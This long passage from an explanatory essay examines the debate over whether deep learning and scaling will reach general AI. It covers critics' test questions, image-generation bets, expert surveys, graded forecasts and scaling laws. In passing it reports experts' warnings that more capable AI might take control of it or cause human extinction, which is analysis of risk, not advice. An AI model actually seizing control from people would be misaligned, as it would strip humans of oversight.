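Davis and Marcus said that the questions they used to test GPT-3 were not a representative sample. They had tried candidate questions on AI Dungeon, a game that used a version of GPT-3, and dropped those it handled sensibly without recording how many they dropped. Because the remaining questions were chosen to be hard for GPT-3, its success rate on ordinary questions could be much higher.

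Branwen considered their critique even worse than Marcus's earlier one of GPT-2. He has also argued that prompting can show that a model knows something but not that it doesn't, because a better prompt might bring out the knowledge. This is a reasonable warning against hasty conclusions, but anyone who applied it strictly could dismiss every failure, and prompting could no longer test the scaling hypothesis.

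Random variation in a model's answers can mislead critics and defenders alike. In March 2022 the economist Gary Smith found that GPT-3 gave sensible answers to questions it had failed in January. Some evasive answers improved overnight. Asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, GPT-3 said one day that it depended on the situation and the next day chose the match. Smith concluded that OpenAI's contractors were rewriting the answers by hand. According to the blog post *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), he withdrew the charge after OpenAI denied it. A commenter on the post asked the campfire question several times in a row and got both good and bad answers. Smith had probably mistaken random variation for manual corrections, at least in part, although an unannounced update could also have contributed.

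The dispute resumed after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In a New York Times essay, Marcus wrote that GPT-5 had failed simple mathematical questions, couldn't count reliably and gave absurd answers to old riddles. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, answered him point by point. He said the counting claim relied on a single question designed to trip the system up. The riddles were altered versions of famous ones, with different answers, and GPT-5 did well on the originals. He wanted critics to say whether they had gone looking for the failure, whether the question was typical, and whether "can't" meant never, not reliably or not perfectly.

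Mowshowitz's questions are reasonable, and a newspaper reader could not have answered them from Marcus's examples. But altered riddles are still informative. A careful reader who knows the original will notice the change, so a system that misses it may be relying on familiarity. Even a low failure rate can be too high for some purposes. Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026) that the main problem with generative AI is reliability, which a test that requires only 50 per cent success does not measure.

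### The bet on image generators

In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw foxes, astronauts and lipstick, but when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Such requests test compositionality, the ability to build a whole from parts in the specified arrangement. Alexander expected slightly better models to fix the problem. A reader called Vitor thought fixing it would require an internal model of the world, so they bet $100.

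Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of the bet. On 1 June 2025, the best available image generator would make ten pictures for each of five prompts, one of which asked for a digital picture of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. Branwen would settle disagreements.

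Alexander declared victory in his bet on AI progress in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, using pictures from Google's Imagen. His readers objected, and Edwin Chen, the head of Surge AI, had his professional raters check the pictures. They accepted only the one of a cat in a top hat. Chen (2024) ruled in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that newer models had also failed, although Metaculus' *AI Image Model Bet in 2023* (2022) shows a community forecast of a 90 per cent chance that one would succeed by the end of 2023.

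| Date | Generator | Prompts right, out of five | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI's raters |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Chen |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander, with Branwen's agreement |

*Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* credited that model with four of the five scenes. The terms were lenient. They allowed ten attempts per prompt, so a generator that drew a scene correctly only one time in ten would still pass 65 per cent of the time. But ChatGPT produced all five scenes on the first attempt, so its success did not depend on the extra attempts.

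Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, treated the result as evidence that understanding consists of matching deeper patterns. Marcus conceded the bet but rejected that conclusion. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he noted that the prompts had been public for three years, so developers might have trained on them, and that success on five prompts does not establish a general ability. He asked the same system to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found that it failed on a more complicated picture of a fox, a raven and a newspaper.

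Davis (2025) supplied better evidence of progress than the bet did, because he repeated a larger set of tests and reported the successes. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, he gave ChatGPT 17 requests, such as a rabbit with four ears, with up to three attempts at each. ChatGPT had failed 11 in November 2024. In July 2025 it failed only four of those, and its mistakes were mostly closer to the request. It also failed a new request for a bicycle with both pedals visible and correctly aligned. The 17 requests were public too, but the size of the improvement is hard to reconcile with Marcus's 2022 statement that there had been "zero qualitative change" between earlier models.

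### The AI effect

Alexander's complaint that critics always find another task has a long history. In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck described an "odd paradox" in which AI's successes become part of other fields and leave AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. People call this the AI effect. According to a saying attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, AI is whatever machines haven't done yet. Many had considered chess a test of intelligence, but when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said it had merely calculated.

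Defenders of deep learning say critics are moving the goalposts. If every success is taken to show that the task didn't require intelligence, no success can ever count. But a success can also show that a test was poor. Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess, which was a good reason to stop using the game as a test of general ability. A reader of the GPT-4 post added that nobody has an exact definition of flexible human intelligence, so critics may fairly keep pointing to new gaps as long as models lack abilities that clearly matter.

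The difference is whether a critic names the test beforehand. Marcus says his goalposts have not moved since *Rebooting AI*, the 2019 book he wrote with Davis, and his categories have been stable. His explanations for success are more flexible. In May 2026 he attributed much of the recent progress to symbolic tools such as code interpreters and called that progress a vindication of hybrid systems. He may be right, but this creates a new version of the AI effect, in which a success no longer counts as a success of deep learning.

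### A wall for one recipe

Deep learning can keep advancing even when one training method reaches diminishing returns. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, made this argument after reports in late 2024 that larger pre-training runs were yielding less. Its *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* accepts that the gains from pre-training may have levelled off. But developers also improve models after pre-training, in what is called post-training, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to programming problems. Reasoning models gain further by using more computation when they answer.

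CFG argues that these gains reinforce each other. A model that reasons for longer finds more correct answers, and developers can use those answers to train it further. CFG compares the situation to the car industry about fifteen years earlier, when combustion engines were improving more slowly but the first hybrid and electric cars were reaching the market. It expects the change of method to make future progress less predictable, and does not claim that the new gains will continue for as long as the old ones did.

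At the Cambridge Union in 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he thought AI would need another breakthrough before it could discover new physics, but that the peak of the hill the field was already climbing was "still pretty far away". Marcus took the remark about needing a breakthrough as a concession to his view. A reader replied that it is a weak claim to say there is a wall without saying how far away it is.

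Marcus's New York Times essay said GPT-5 showed decisively that scaling had lost steam. Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI had designed the model to use less computation and that it was almost certainly smaller than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, so it could not show what a larger model would have achieved. Marcus answered that he had been comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4, and that if OpenAI had chosen not to scale further, this was more reason to think returns were diminishing. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models. Its choice of a cheaper model shows that extra size was not worth the cost at the time, which is a narrower conclusion than either man's.

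In May 2026 Marcus said that "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" had been about the limits of pure scaling. The 2022 essay partly supports him. It raised the possibility of diminishing returns and cited research in which larger models did not improve on measures such as truthfulness and common sense. But its title named deep learning as a whole, and it said that deep learning would turn out to be only a tiny part of what trustworthy AI needs. Reasoning models complicate the distinction between pure scaling and deep learning. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* argued that they are still language models with a lot of extra reinforcement learning. That would make them a form of deep learning that goes beyond pure scaling.

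Mowshowitz also noticed a gap between Marcus's tone and his forecast. Marcus had said on Twitter that he might agree with someone who expected AGI in 8 to 15 years. Mowshowitz thought this was alarmingly soon and that readers of the essay would never have guessed it.

### What each side would accept as proof

Past successes do not guarantee the next one. Marcus calls the assumption that they do the "trillion pound baby" fallacy, because a baby that kept doubling its weight every four months would weigh a trillion pounds at about age twelve. Alexander admitted in 2022 that he was only extrapolating from a few past cases, which did not prove Marcus wrong. Those cases were also selected, much like his six questions. Invented facts were a standard complaint about GPT-3, and even Marcus's critics accept that GPT-5 still produced them, though less often.

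Alexander could have lost his bet because it had a deadline and a pass mark, but he has set no such test for his broader view that understanding is deep pattern matching. He thought models would be able to draw the complicated fox picture once they could plan a drawing in stages, an ability that developers might add by hand or that might emerge from training. If developers added it by hand, Marcus could claim the result as support for hybrids.

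Sutton and Hinton gave no dates for their general claims, but Hinton gave one for a narrower claim in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. In 2022 Marcus reported in Nautilus that deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Mowshowitz, who agrees with him about much else, put the actual share at about 40 per cent at the end of that period.

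Marcus wrote in 2022 that he could retire if language models overcame their weak understanding of the physical and psychological world without symbolic help. That condition has become hard to meet, because he now counts the leading systems as hybrids that have such help. His later forecasts are easier to check. He predicted in 2025 that failures of compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, though he did not define "easy". In May 2026 he guessed that Anthropic's Mythos model would score under 20 per cent, and perhaps under 10, on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of how many online jobs an AI can do.

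The GPT-4 post proposed a fairer contest, asking Marcus for questions that GPT-4 would fail and GPT-5 would mostly still fail. A reader went further and said that if some class of problems really stays hard, someone should be able to build a benchmark that successive models keep failing. The questions would have to stay secret, and ordinary people would have to answer them too. Chollet's ARC puzzles came close to this, since he kept some of them private and language models did badly on them until OpenAI's o3.

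## What surveys of experts show and why experts disagree

Several groups have asked AI researchers how far current methods can go and when machines will match people. The results depend heavily on who replied and how the questions were worded, and some press reports left out both.

### The AAAI survey of 2025

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which held the 1984 panel on AI winters, published a report on the future of the field. AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi of IBM, picked 24 experienced researchers to write about 17 topics, and the society surveyed other researchers on the same topics. According to AAAI (2025), 475 people replied. Of these, 67 per cent worked mainly at universities and 19 per cent in companies, about a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

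The best-known result is that 76 per cent of those who answered the AGI questions thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, but TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* presented the figure as the opinion of all 475. Just over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, 36 per cent those on hype, and 31 per cent those on robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

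The Decoder's headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* also narrowed the question, which covered every current approach but concerned only making them larger. LeCun and Marcus could both answer "unlikely", although they disagree about what should come next. The result suggests that most of these respondents thought the field needed something new, but it doesn't show that they thought deep learning had a ceiling. The project ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when reasoning models had only just appeared, and respondents may have disagreed about whether such models counted as scaling.

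Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, a member of the panel, criticized the vast investment in scaling when New Scientist asked him about the survey. But he also co-chaired the report's chapter on safety, which warns that machines more capable than people might take control.

The figure on hype comes from the AAAI report's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, chaired by the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks. Forty-seven per cent of respondents disagreed and 32 per cent strongly disagreed with the statement "The current perception of AI capabilities matches the reality of AI research and development", a total of 79 per cent. Only 36 per cent of the 475 people surveyed chose this topic, so the 79 per cent represents about 135 people, or 28 per cent of everyone who took the survey. People annoyed by hype were probably more likely to choose it, and the chapter warns of this bias.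 Someone who thinks the public underestimates AI would also have disagreed with the statement, but few respondents seem to have meant that, because 74 per cent said hype was driving the direction of research.

The answers on reasoning could support Marcus's view. Asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques a system would need to reach human-level reasoning, 61.8 per cent of respondents said at least half. Their answers are hard to interpret because a system's symbolic share depends on what one counts. AlphaGo's search takes up little program code next to networks with millions of weights, so its symbolic share could be tiny or large. AAAI has also long been a venue for research on logic and planning, and its community may value symbolic methods more than machine learning researchers in general do.

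Cybernews ran a much smaller online survey of 103 researchers in early October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In it, 52.4 per cent thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 per cent thought current methods were enough, and 26.2 per cent thought they might be. But 22.3 per cent said AGI already existed, and another 43.7 per cent expected it within five years. These last two groups total 68 people, and 54 people said a breakthrough was necessary, so at least 19 must have said both that AGI required a breakthrough and that it already existed or would arrive within five years.

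### When experts expect machines to match people

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has asked AI researchers almost the same questions since 2016, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each respondent gives several years, each paired with the probability that such machines will exist by then. The analysts fit a curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent.

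That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that it was 2042 in the latest round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The biggest change came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the 50 per cent date was 2098. That is 56 years after the 2042 date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply. The two dates are hard to reconcile, because machines that can do every task should be able to do the occupations made up of those tasks. The gap shows that many researchers do not have a settled forecast for a survey to record. They may be more cautious when they picture a machine replacing every surgeon and plumber than when they read the abstract phrase "every task".

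The sample also has problems. The researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading venues in 2023, received replies from about 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 of those replies. They think the sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may also attract people optimistic about the field's potential.

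An older survey makes the shift since 2022 look less dramatic. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer gave a 50% chance by about 2040 to 2050 (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). The latest AI Impacts date falls in the same decade, although it is for a much harder test.

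The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, runs a panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In spring 2026 it asked them about AGI, which it defined strictly as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on 90 per cent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). The median expert expected this in 2050, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record in past forecasting contests, in 2047.

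Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 per cent likely. Someone who accepted both that estimate and the median date of 2050 would give AGI a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), and the chance would reach 50 per cent only after that.

The panellists were predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, and forecasts of opinion are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute had previously asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average answer was 23 per cent. Its report first presented this as a 23 per cent probability of rapid progress. But an expert who is sure that 23 panellists in 100 will choose "rapid" would see almost no chance that the panel as a whole will. The institute corrected the wording after a critic who writes as titotal objected,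 according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

Volunteers on the forecasting site Metaculus expect AGI much sooner, but under different definitions. One question concerns a "weakly general" system, which must pass a Turing test (imitating a person in conversation), do well on a school mathematics exam and learn to play Montezuma's Revenge. Another concerns a system that can also pass a tougher Turing test and direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car.

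| Forecasters | Event | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI beats strong professionals at 90 per cent of non-physical tasks | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
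| Metaculus users, July 2026 | General AI, including the robot test | October 2032 |

The definitions don't explain all of these differences. The second Metaculus test includes physical work, which the expert panel's definition leaves out, yet the site's users expect AI to pass it 18 years earlier. One reason may be that passing a fixed set of tests is easier than outperforming professionals at their jobs. Another may be that people who choose to forecast AI on a website are unusually optimistic about it.

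### Forecasts that have come due

Experts also disagree more widely than averages show. In a 2025 survey of the institute's panel, a quarter of the experts saw at least an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter put the chance at 30 per cent or less.

Some shorter-term forecasts are now old enough to check. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 11 prominent predictions, of which five had reached their deadline by September 2026. Only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The four that did not were Hinton's about radiologists, Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90 per cent of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any one person by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's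 that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site is unsigned and covers the most attention-getting predictions, so its score is a poor estimate of how often forecasters in general are right.

Musk's 2024 prediction did include a date. Marcus publicly disagreed with it, and according to Marcus in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stakes of a bet against it to $10 million.

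Forecasters who grade themselves are often more informative. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes a scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years. Its February 2026 self-assessment estimated that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as expected and moved the forecast for AGI to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). The investor Nathan Benaich also grades the predictions in his yearly State of AI Report. He counted two of his ten from 2025 as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. His 2026 list ends with "AGI 2027". Lee points out that Benaich did not define AGI, so nobody can grade that prediction.

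The Forecasting Research Institute's experts have tended to predict too little progress. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating it. This is compatible with the failed predictions of Musk and Altman, which were about much more than test scores. A system can pass a test earlier than experts expected and still take longer than executives promised to change the way people work.

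Forecasters' short-term accuracy has not yet shown who is right about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well on questions about 2025, and the later group's slight lead could be due to chance.

### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

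On 30 December 2024 Marcus agreed on a test with someone who expects rapid progress. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, had left OpenAI that October. Under the terms in Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

- follow a film it has not seen before, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond its literal text
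- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
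- turn mathematical proofs written for people into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage left out tasks that need a robot. They allow some tailoring to each task, but not ten entirely separate systems. As a guide, a task can take about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Judges whom both men accept will decide, and may take months. After a mathematician objected that the proof test was too vague, the two softened it. A system now has to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all of them correctly. The papers can rely only on results already in computer-checked libraries or within easy reach of them.

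If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. These odds are fair to Brundage only if he is at least 91 per cent sure of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000), while Marcus needs only a 9 per cent chance. But both have promised to give the money whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charity.

Brundage can't win the bet with only the seven tasks that do not involve Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel standards. Even a system that did all seven would have to achieve one of the prize-level tasks as well, or two if it failed one of the seven. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance. Even so, they thought it 96 per cent likely that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030.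 The bet is still open, with more than a year to run.

### The division among Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, now disagree about where deep learning is heading and how dangerous it is.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought general intelligence was 30 to 50 years away, then cut his estimate to between 5 and 20. He argued that many copies of the same digital network can each train on different text and then average the changes to their weights, so every copy gains what the others have learned. People have to pass on knowledge in sentences, which carry far less information. Hinton concluded that computers may already have a better way of learning than the brain. His argument explains why a language model can know more than any person, but it does not show that the model can reason as well.

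Bengio also shortened his forecast in 2023, to between 5 and 20 years. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing its own goals. He is less sure than Hinton that progress will continue, but he thinks governments should prepare in case it does.

LeCun rejects such warnings and the idea that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. He expects better systems to arrive gradually, giving engineers time to make them safe. In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but LeCun did not.

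Marcus shares LeCun's doubts about language models but, like Bengio, wants governments to act. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median respondent estimated a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. The researchers cautioned that nobody knows how accurate expert opinions are on such questions.

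People who oppose regulation have also used doubts about progress to dismiss warnings of AI disaster. GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, despite doing very well on benchmarks. *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovenian version of Lovely's article for MIT Technology Review, quotes two advisers to Donald Trump. David Sacks said the predictions of people warning of disaster had been wrong, and Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that had now effectively been disproved. The reaction to one product was too little evidence for such broad conclusions.

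### The mathematicians' declaration

A group of mathematicians and other scholars published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* on 2 June 2026. It grew out of a conference in Leiden the previous September, after which a working group of 16 spent eight months on the text. One of them told Gizmodo that they published it only once they had reached full consensus (*A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*).

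More than 150 professors backed the declaration at its launch, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). Later that month it had over 2,600 signatories, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* lists Fields Medalists Terence Tao and Peter Scholze among the declaration's supporters.

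The headlines came from a short passage for policymakers titled "Don't believe the hype". In it, the signatories say that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to exaggerate what their products can do, and advise governments to consult experts instead of relying on press releases. Elsewhere they object that companies announce mathematical results without publishing enough for others to check them, and play down the earlier human work that made the results possible. They also object to using particular mathematical tasks to measure how well a commercial product reasons in general.

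AI companies find mathematics attractive because a computer can check a formal proof automatically, so a developer can generate huge numbers of problems and reward a model whenever its proof is correct. But this strategy often depends on the assumption that skill at proving theorems will carry over to other kinds of reasoning. That assumption is reasonable to question, because few fields offer an equally reliable way to check answers.

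The declaration says AI may already have opened a significant new chapter in the history of mathematics, and much of it deals with credit, jobs and the independence of research rather than with whether AI is good at mathematics. Tao and Scholze could both support it, despite their different attitudes to AI. Tao thinks AI is changing mathematics so much that the whole profession needs rethinking, according to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*. Scholze avoids AI in his own thinking and prefers not to read text it has produced, The Next Web reported.

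Christoph Sorger, the union's secretary general, did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. The signatures are therefore good evidence of widespread concern, but they don't show how many mathematicians think companies exaggerate AI's abilities. In Silicon Reckoner's *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*, Michael Harris of Columbia University, who co-wrote the mathematicians' text, complained that reporters kept misreading it as an expression of fear.

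### Explanations for the disagreement

One explanation is that today's dispute continues the old quarrel between symbolic and neural researchers. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved in the perceptron controversy and argued in a 1996 study that Minsky and Papert's proofs did not defeat neural networks by themselves. In his account, researchers came to treat the proofs as decisive while symbolic AI was establishing itself and competing for the same funding. In *Neurons Spike Back* (2018), Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières studied which authors scientific papers cite together and found that the symbolic and neural camps formed largely separate communities, each of which had dominated the field at different times.

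This history is well documented, and it helps explain why Marcus and LeCun argued so bitterly in 2018 about ideas that were more alike than they sounded. But it cannot explain the divisions of 2026. LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever doubt language models even though they belong to the learning camp, and LeCun and Hinton now disagree after decades on the same side.

Another explanation for the disagreement is money. Mind Matters reports that Harris told AFP the main laboratories are in "a competition to the death" and use mathematics to attract investors. In 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he was "70 to 80% there" on the way to AGI, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Such claims benefit a company that needs outside capital. Critics have financial interests too, since Marcus sells books about the failings of AI, and LeCun and Sutskever have raised billions of dollars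 between them for companies whose success depends on language models not being enough.

Financial incentives exist, but they do not reliably predict what people believe. Sacks, a technology investor, dismissed predictions of disaster, while Hinton gave up a job at Google to make them. Most of the missed forecasts on AI Forecast Ledger came from heads of companies, but so did many of the most publicized forecasts. A fair test would compare people with and without a financial stake on the same questions.

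Staff at the leading companies also use new systems months before anyone else, which may make them more confident. When Brockman made his remark, OpenAI had reportedly just finished the first stage of training on a model that outsiders could not try. The AI Impacts results partly fit this explanation, since researchers' predicted dates moved most in the survey taken after ChatGPT's public release. But Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and LeCun had access to Meta's systems until the end of 2025, and neither concluded that scaling would be enough.

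The strongest evidence on why experts disagree is that they mean different things by AGI. When AI Impacts asked about occupations instead of tasks, the expected date moved by 56 years. Company leaders differ even more. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has said that AGI already exists, but he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Brockman meant AI that could do almost any intellectual task on a computer, even if its abilities remained uneven.

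Academics disagree in a similar way. In early 2026 an essay in Nature argued that AGI had already arrived. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the essay relied on a changed definition. They said the term originally meant reliable, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, which good benchmark scores do not establish. They are right that many early definitions stressed generality. But those definitions varied, and none specified how reliable a system must be, so part of the disagreement would remain even if everyone went back to the original meaning.

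Experts who agree on a definition can still disagree about forecasts. Marcus and Brundage accepted the same ten tasks as strong evidence of general intelligence, but Brundage offered ten-to-one odds on an outcome that most Metaculus forecasters thought unlikely. Epoch AI describes a similar disagreement between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize. Their forecasts for AGI differ by decades, largely because they disagree about how much rapid gains on benchmarks will speed up AI research and change the wider economy.

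## Do larger models keep getting better?

Forecasters who interpret the same benchmark results differently often disagree about the gains from larger models and more computation. Researchers have measured these gains most precisely for pre-training, in which models learn to predict text.

### The scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers of many sizes, the largest with about 1.5 billion weights, and looked for a pattern in their errors. A language model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The researchers averaged this loss over a large amount of text. The loss is 2.3 if the model gives the right token a 10 per cent chance, and 0.69 if it gives it a 50 per cent chance.

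With enough text and a network of suitable size, the average loss L depended on the training computation C according to

L = k · C^(−0.05),

where k is a constant. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times as much computation, or slightly more than a million times. The pattern held while computation grew by a factor of about 100 million, and the team saw no sign of it weakening. They added that the curve had to flatten eventually, because the loss cannot fall to zero.

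A developer also has to decide how to divide extra computation between a larger network and more text. For ten times as much computation, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a network 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They gave two reasons for the earlier mistake. Kaplan's team had reduced the size of the training steps on the same schedule in every run, whatever its length, which made short runs look worse than they had to. Many of its models also had fewer than 100 million weights, too few to reveal a slight bend in the curve.

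To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter as many weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better on a wide range of tests. GPT-3 and its rivals had therefore been too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

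Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula with a floor,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next. Their fit put E at 1.69 and implies a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla, so most of its remaining error was unavoidable. The table applies both formulas to a model like Chinchilla, with size and text growing equally in the second.

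| Growth in computation | Loss remaining, Kaplan and colleagues | Loss remaining, Hoffmann and colleagues | Avoidable loss remaining, Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% | 96% | 71% |
| 100 times | 79% | 94% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% | 89% | 13% |

The last row extends both formulas far beyond the models the researchers trained, so it only illustrates how they differ. If the loss has a floor of 1.69, no amount of computation could halve it. But the avoidable part falls by about 29 per cent for each tenfold increase in computation, much faster than the total. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, therefore recommends subtracting the floor before looking for a straight line, and treating a scaling law as an empirical model of the measured range, since its slope can change outside it.

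### Diminishing returns or predictable progress

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI and computation, called these returns extremely poor in his essay *The Scaling Paradox*. Each further cut in the loss costs ten times as much as the last. He thinks rapid progress mostly reflects how fast spending has grown.

In a February 2025 blog post, Sam Altman drew the opposite conclusion from almost the same observation. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so developers can keep getting predictable gains by spending more. He also thought that each equal step in intelligence was worth far more than the last. Predictability is itself valuable to a company deciding whether to spend hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most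 a ten-thousandth of the computation.

Ord and Altman agree on the formula but disagree about the value of a slightly lower loss, which the formula does not measure. Small improvements can matter a lot when a task has many steps. By LeCun's formula for accumulating errors, raising the success rate per step from 80 to 90 per cent roughly triples the chance of finishing a ten-step task, from 11 to 35 per cent. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford used this kind of reasoning in 2023 to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models. All-or-nothing scoring can make a smooth improvement look like a jump.

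How bad the returns look also depends on how fast computation grows. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation used to train leading models increases four to five times a year. At that rate, a millionfold increase would take between eight and a half and ten years. That is slower than some company announcements claim, but it is not a wall unless money, chips, electricity or text runs out first.

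### The reports of November 2024

On 9 November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. One employee said Orion was better at language but might not beat earlier models at coding. Marcus immediately said this confirmed that language models had reached diminishing returns.

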